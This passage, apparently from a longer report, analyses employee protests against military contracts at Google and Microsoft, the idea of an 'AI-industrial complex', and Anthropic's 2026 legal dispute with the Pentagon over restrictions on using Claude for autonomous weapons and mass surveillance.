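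The successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 7 December 2022. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion and reported that it too would cover secret and top-secret data. Microsoft was still supplying the Pentagon's cloud but no longer had the contract to itself. Oracle got a share after losing its complaint to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and its lawsuit.

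Google's part in JEDI's successor makes its 2018 exit look less principled. Google could reply that a shared contract lets a supplier decline individual orders, which is a real difference. But Google said its weapons pledge had kept it out of JEDI, and that pledge was still in force in 2022, when it joined a similar contract after the Pentagon stopped seeking a single supplier. The new cloud also served military operations.

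### From HoloLens to IVAS

The headset raised the question of weapons more directly. HoloLens is a commercial product that lays computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. Its engineers had expected architects, surgeons and gamers to use it, and the military had used it for training. On 20 November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract for a combat version, IVAS. PC Gamer's *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees* gives the sum as $479,197,708.33. The contract paid for prototypes and could lead to orders for more than 100,000 headsets.

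*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes the headset the Army wanted, a see-through display with thermal and low-light cameras, worn with a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The display would also show the view from the soldier's rifle sight, sent wirelessly. The headset would not fire anything, but would help a soldier find an enemy and aim. Helping a soldier aim is much closer to the phrase "directly facilitate injury" in Google's public pledge than labelling drone footage was. Microsoft had no comparable pledge for its employees to cite.

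The second letter, dated 22 February 2019 and addressed to Smith and chief executive Satya Nadella, appears in full in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army*. The signatories objected to helping one country's government "increase lethality" with tools they had built. They took the term from the contract, whose stated aim was a platform offering "increased lethality, mobility, and situational awareness". They also feared the headset would make war resemble a video game and distance soldiers from the killing.

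Their most original complaint was that they had not consented to the work. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. Smith's offer of a transfer was useless to engineers who had finished their part of HoloLens before the army contract existed, and of little use to current staff if Microsoft did not tell them what their work was for. The signatories demanded that Microsoft cancel IVAS, stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy saying so, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce it. Microsoft already had an internal AI ethics review body, AETHER, but the signatories called it opaque and too weak to prevent weapons development.

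The signatories' complaint about consent supports less than they wanted. Engineers sell their work to an employer, and few would expect a permanent veto over how the employer later uses it. But they can fairly ask for notice, and a published policy would have given them that before they built anything.

The letter had more than 50 signatures at first and more than 250 by 25 February, about one for every 500 Microsoft employees. Nadella publicly rejected the demands that day. The letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 Google letter, which had thousands, and it asked the company to give up a contract worth far more than Maven.

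### Ten thousand headsets in storage

In March 2021 the Army followed the prototypes with a production deal worth up to about $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the headset later complained of its weight and bulk and reported nausea, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026).

GAO concluded in 2026 that the programme had delivered no operational capability after three acquisition efforts in eight years. The effort cost nearly $2 billion. The Army will store the nearly 10,000 units it bought of the first two versions, though it may use some for testing. According to Seck's summary in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026), the auditors found that the Army moved into production with little evidence from realistic trials and did not run an operational test of the second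 version. The third version still performed poorly in low light and put too much weight on the helmet, and users found it less useful than their existing equipment.

Microsoft asked in February 2025 to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and the Army agreed in April. The Army also cancelled the next trial and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. A new programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, replaced it, and Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America are building competing prototypes. By August 2026 Army Rangers had tried Anduril's first model, and the company was preparing 170 units of a redesigned model for tests in early 2027. An Anduril executive said a production award could come in fiscal 2028.

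Nothing in this record suggests that the protest hurt IVAS. The employees had feared that the headset would make killing easier, but soldiers did not want to wear the one the Army received. The move to Anduril partly addresses the complaint about consent, since people who join a defence company know what they will be building. But Anduril's partner on the headset is Meta, as Bort reported in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (2025), and Meta's engineers, like the HoloLens team, mostly joined a company that sells to consumers.

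### Nadella's argument from democracy

Nadella told CNN Business (2019) that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", because those institutions protect people's freedoms. He said the choice should not depend on "arbitrary action by a single company", whether 50 or 100,000 of its employees objected.

A company that refuses to sell to the military does not usually overrule the voters, as Nadella's argument assumes it does. An elected government is entitled to raise an army and buy equipment for it, but not to buy from any particular company. A legislature that wants to compel companies can pass a law, as Congress did with the Defense Production Act of 1950. Magic Leap, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had all competed for the headset contract, so if Microsoft had refused, the Army would have gone to another supplier.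 Nadella's argument is stronger when there are few suppliers. In 2021 the Pentagon thought that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its cloud requirements, and if both had refused, a few executives would have blocked something that elected officials had decided to buy. The JEDI letter aimed at roughly that outcome when it asked workers at every technology company to refuse.

A company's refusal to do military work doesn't have to be arbitrary. In the headset letter, Microsoft workers asked for a public policy, which would have let the Army know in advance what the company would not build.

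*Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) objects to the word "withhold" because the Army was paying Microsoft to develop something new, not asking for a finished product. The article also argues that scientists must consider how a government, even a democratic one, may use their inventions. It cites napalm, which an American chemist developed and the American military dropped on Japanese cities. It concedes that Microsoft might have weighed the matter and decided to go ahead, perhaps because a better display would help soldiers tell civilians from combatants. But it criticizes Nadella for treating the fact that the customer was a democracy as a reason not to weigh the matter at all. This criticism seems right, because democratic control is a reason to trust an army more but cannot settle whether a particular product is a good idea.

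Microsoft did not apply the argument to individual employees, since Smith had told them they could move to other projects. If an engineer may decline to arm an elected government without wronging the voters, it is not obvious why a company may not do the same. Nadella could reply that a company's refusal has far larger effects. That is true, but it is an objection to the effects and not to refusal itself. The offer of transfers also works only while few people accept it. If enough of the necessary engineers asked to move, Microsoft would have to deny some transfers or give up the contract.

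The argument is weakest when the customer is a foreign state. Nadella spoke of institutions "we have elected", but Microsoft's staff and users live all over the world, and most of them did not elect the American government or any other government that buys from the company. The people an army watches or attacks generally can't vote in its country either. CNN Business noted in the same article that the Israeli military had already received some HoloLens headsets. Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in them.

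### The Israeli unit's use of Azure

Microsoft eventually withheld technology from the military of an elected government, Israel. Employees in No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned since 2024 for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

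On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review by outside lawyers nine days later. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that the company does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

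Meanwhile, Microsoft dismissed two employees who had disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary events in April 2025, and four more over protests in August that included a sit-in at Smith's office.

The reporting probably did more than the protest to bring about the decision. The campaign had gone on for more than a year without a comparable result, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the Guardian's story. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the August protests fell within those seven weeks. The scope of the decision is stronger evidence. The protesters wanted Microsoft to cut off the whole Israeli military, but it disabled only services connected with the surveillance that the journalists had described, and kept its other Israeli defence contracts. The protesters had lacked a documented use that broke Microsoft's terms of service, and the story supplied one. Smith thanked the Guardian for information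 that Microsoft could not have obtained without looking into a customer's data, though the company had just fired protesters and had little reason to credit them.

The protest may still have made the story harder for executives to ignore, by showing them that their own staff would keep raising the issue. Insiders also helped the journalists, who drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources within the company. It is not publicly known whether any of those sources belonged to the campaign. The campaigners welcomed the decision and kept demanding that Microsoft end the remaining contracts.

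## The debate over an AI-industrial complex

People now cite the protests at Google and Microsoft as evidence in a larger debate over whether AI companies and the armed forces together have too much power over public decisions. The debate takes its terms from President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general. In his *Farewell Address* (1961), Eisenhower observed that a permanent arms industry alongside a huge standing military was new to the United States. He called the combination the military-industrial complex and warned against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought." He thought the country needed both, and the word "unsought" implies that they could gain such influence without conspiring. He also warned, in a less often quoted passage, that public policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite.

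President Joe Biden echoed Eisenhower's farewell address in his own, *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (2025). DW reported that Biden was concerned about the rise of a "tech-industrial complex" and that he himself drew the parallel with Eisenhower. But Biden was mostly worried about misinformation and the power of social media companies, not about military contracts. The anthropologist Roberto González came closer to Eisenhower's meaning in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, which argued that big technology companies and venture capital are transforming the military-industrial complex.

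The phrase "AI-industrial complex" is loose, but it implies three testable claims: AI companies and the military depend on each other, people move between them, and together they shape public policy.

### Money and dependence

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026 eight companies had agreements for its classified networks. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other vehicles and only about $1.2 billion for software.

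These sums are tiny for the largest suppliers. If Google received its whole $200 million over two years, plus a full quarter of the $9 billion cloud contract that replaced JEDI, the total would be about $500 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of one percent of the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Google has other military business, but the total could be several times larger and still be under 1%. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government.

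González calculated that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. But companies can earn far less than a contract's ceiling. The whole IVAS programme, for example, cost less than a tenth of the ceiling on Microsoft's production deal.

A good objection to the analogy with Eisenhower's arms makers is that a company that earns almost nothing from defence can walk away. Google did so twice in 2018, and its business did not noticeably suffer. Defenders of the analogy reply that revenue is the wrong measure, because small contracts can lead to bigger ones, as Google's sales staff hoped Maven would. The government also decides which chips a company may export and which mergers it may complete, so executives have reasons to please it beyond defence revenue. Some suppliers do resemble arms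 makers, notably Anduril and, to a lesser degree, Palantir.

The reply shows that the state has power over these companies, but Eisenhower was concerned about an industry that needed military spending and lobbied to keep it high. The Pentagon depends on Google and Microsoft more than they depend on it, because it cannot build a leading AI model itself and only a handful of companies can sell it one.

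### People and policy

The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020. He was still Alphabet's executive chairman when Google won the Maven work in September 2017. Nobody has shown that he steered the contract to Google. In November 2017, he told a conference that people in technology worried about the military-industrial complex using their work to kill people wrongly.

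Moves between the military and technology companies have since become more common. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta and the chief product officer of OpenAI.

The best evidence on policy is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and his deputy was Robert Work, who had approved Maven at the Pentagon. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies that later shared the Pentagon's cloud contract. This looks much like the elite that Eisenhower described. But the commission's influence had limits. In 2021 it urged Congress to raise federal spending on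 non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and Congress fell far short of that.

### The protest as a check, a rift or an exception

Critics of the alliance see the 2018 protest as a brief check on it. They include González, the defence analyst William Hartung and Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the protests at Google and now runs the messaging service Signal. In a 2021 essay, "The Steep Cost of Capture", Whittaker compared the technology companies' hold over AI research with the US military's dominance of science during the Cold War. Google's later conduct fits the critics' view well, since the company joined the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022 and dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. But their view can make the companies and the state look more united than they are.

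Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, thinks Silicon Valley and the military have not been united enough. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley, which grew up on military contracts, turned to trivial consumer products and forgot what it owed the country that made its success possible. They treat the Maven protest as a symptom of this change. Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, had attacked Google in 2019 for leaving Maven while running an AI laboratory in China. Karp and Thiel have an obvious interest in the argument, since Palantir took over much of what Google gave up, though that does not make it wrong.

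The argument assumes that engineers and the military were badly estranged. In 2020, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested this by surveying 160 AI professionals at American companies about working on Pentagon-funded projects. About three quarters were positive or neutral, and the rest were negative. Respondents were drawn to interesting problems and unusual resources, and put off mainly by how the Pentagon might use their work. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects.

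Even a perfectly random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and people who dislike the military may have been more or less likely than others to answer. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The survey suggests there was no general rift, though a determined minority objected. Later protests fit its finding that what the technology is used for matters most. The 2018 letter opposed all warfare technology, whereas most petitions in early 2026 opposed two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

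A third reading is that 2018 was an exception because the government let Google withdraw. The Pentagon was annoyed, but it found other suppliers and later bought from Google again. On this view, which rests mainly on what happened to Anthropic, employees and executives can set limits only while the state tolerates them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and noted that the limits existed only in the written terms, because Anthropic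 could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce them technically.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

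On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

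Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same day, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

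Employees at rival companies had meanwhile organised together. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March. Seeking a joint refusal was a sensible answer to the old objection that if one company refused the work, a competitor would take it.

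It failed within hours of the deadline, when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The pressure had some effect on the terms, though the employees' part in this cannot be separated from the customers'.

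More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in court, arguing that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness. Anthropic had sued in two courts because Hegseth used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

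On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

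The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not relying on Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. According to the under secretary, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit, and no commander would want to depend on such a call. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

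The dispute partly supports the coercion reading. Anthropic stood to lose at most $200 million from the cancelled agreement, but it says the designation has cost it billions in business. Any executive considering a refusal now has to weigh the larger figure. But the threat cannot explain why Google deleted its weapons pledge a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, or why OpenAI loosened its military policy in 2024. Both companies were already moving towards defence work, and coercion mainly affected the terms on which they did it.

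The dispute also complicates the idea of an AI-industrial complex. The government imposed its military AI policy on the companies, which had not jointly shaped it, and punished Anthropic, the one that refused. Yet the government could not easily do without Anthropic. Hegseth's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, and by April officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

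### Why employees lost leverage

Early in 2020, the employees' prospects looked fairly good. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, treating the activists both as a community of experts and as workers bargaining with employers. He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. He thought both conditions would be crucial to any further success, which he considered uncertain.

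Engineers' leverage at Google has weakened. Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and engineers who fear for their jobs can't easily threaten to leave. AI now writes much of the code that companies once needed them for. Leading researchers are still scarce, which is why Alex Turner focused on Jeff Dean in 2026. But this leaves the leverage with a few senior people, who may be close to management or reluctant to use it.

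Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company afterwards closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The Maven protest had spread on an internal mailing list. Organising became harder, and the share of employees who signed protest letters fell. More than 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, or nearly 5%, signed the 2018 letter. Around 1,000 of about 190,000, or 0.5%, signed the April 2026 letter. Some of the difference may reflect changed opinions about the military, but a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know the letter existed.

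Protest also became riskier. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all. The organisers said that some of those dismissed had taken no direct part, which Google denied. The dismissals gave employees a reason to be cautious, although they do not show that Google would fire people for signing a petition, which is much less disruptive than a sit-in.

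These explanations probably matter less than how much Google stood to lose by giving in. The 2018 protest succeeded partly because Google could satisfy its employees by giving up a small contract, and the government did not retaliate. By April 2026, Google had seen what happened to Anthropic, and several competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even a protest as large as the first might have failed under those conditions. The CSET survey supports this view, since it suggests that most of the profession did not share the Maven protesters' objections.

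Staff at Google DeepMind are trying to unionise so that their leverage rests on formal organisation instead of scarce skills. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, however, the statutory procedure gives the union bargaining rights only over pay, hours and holidays. The law protects strikes over issues such as working conditions and the allocation of work, so a strike aimed purely at a military customer would be risky. A recognised union could still help staff organise without relying on the company's mailing lists, and the law would protect members from being dismissed for belonging to it.
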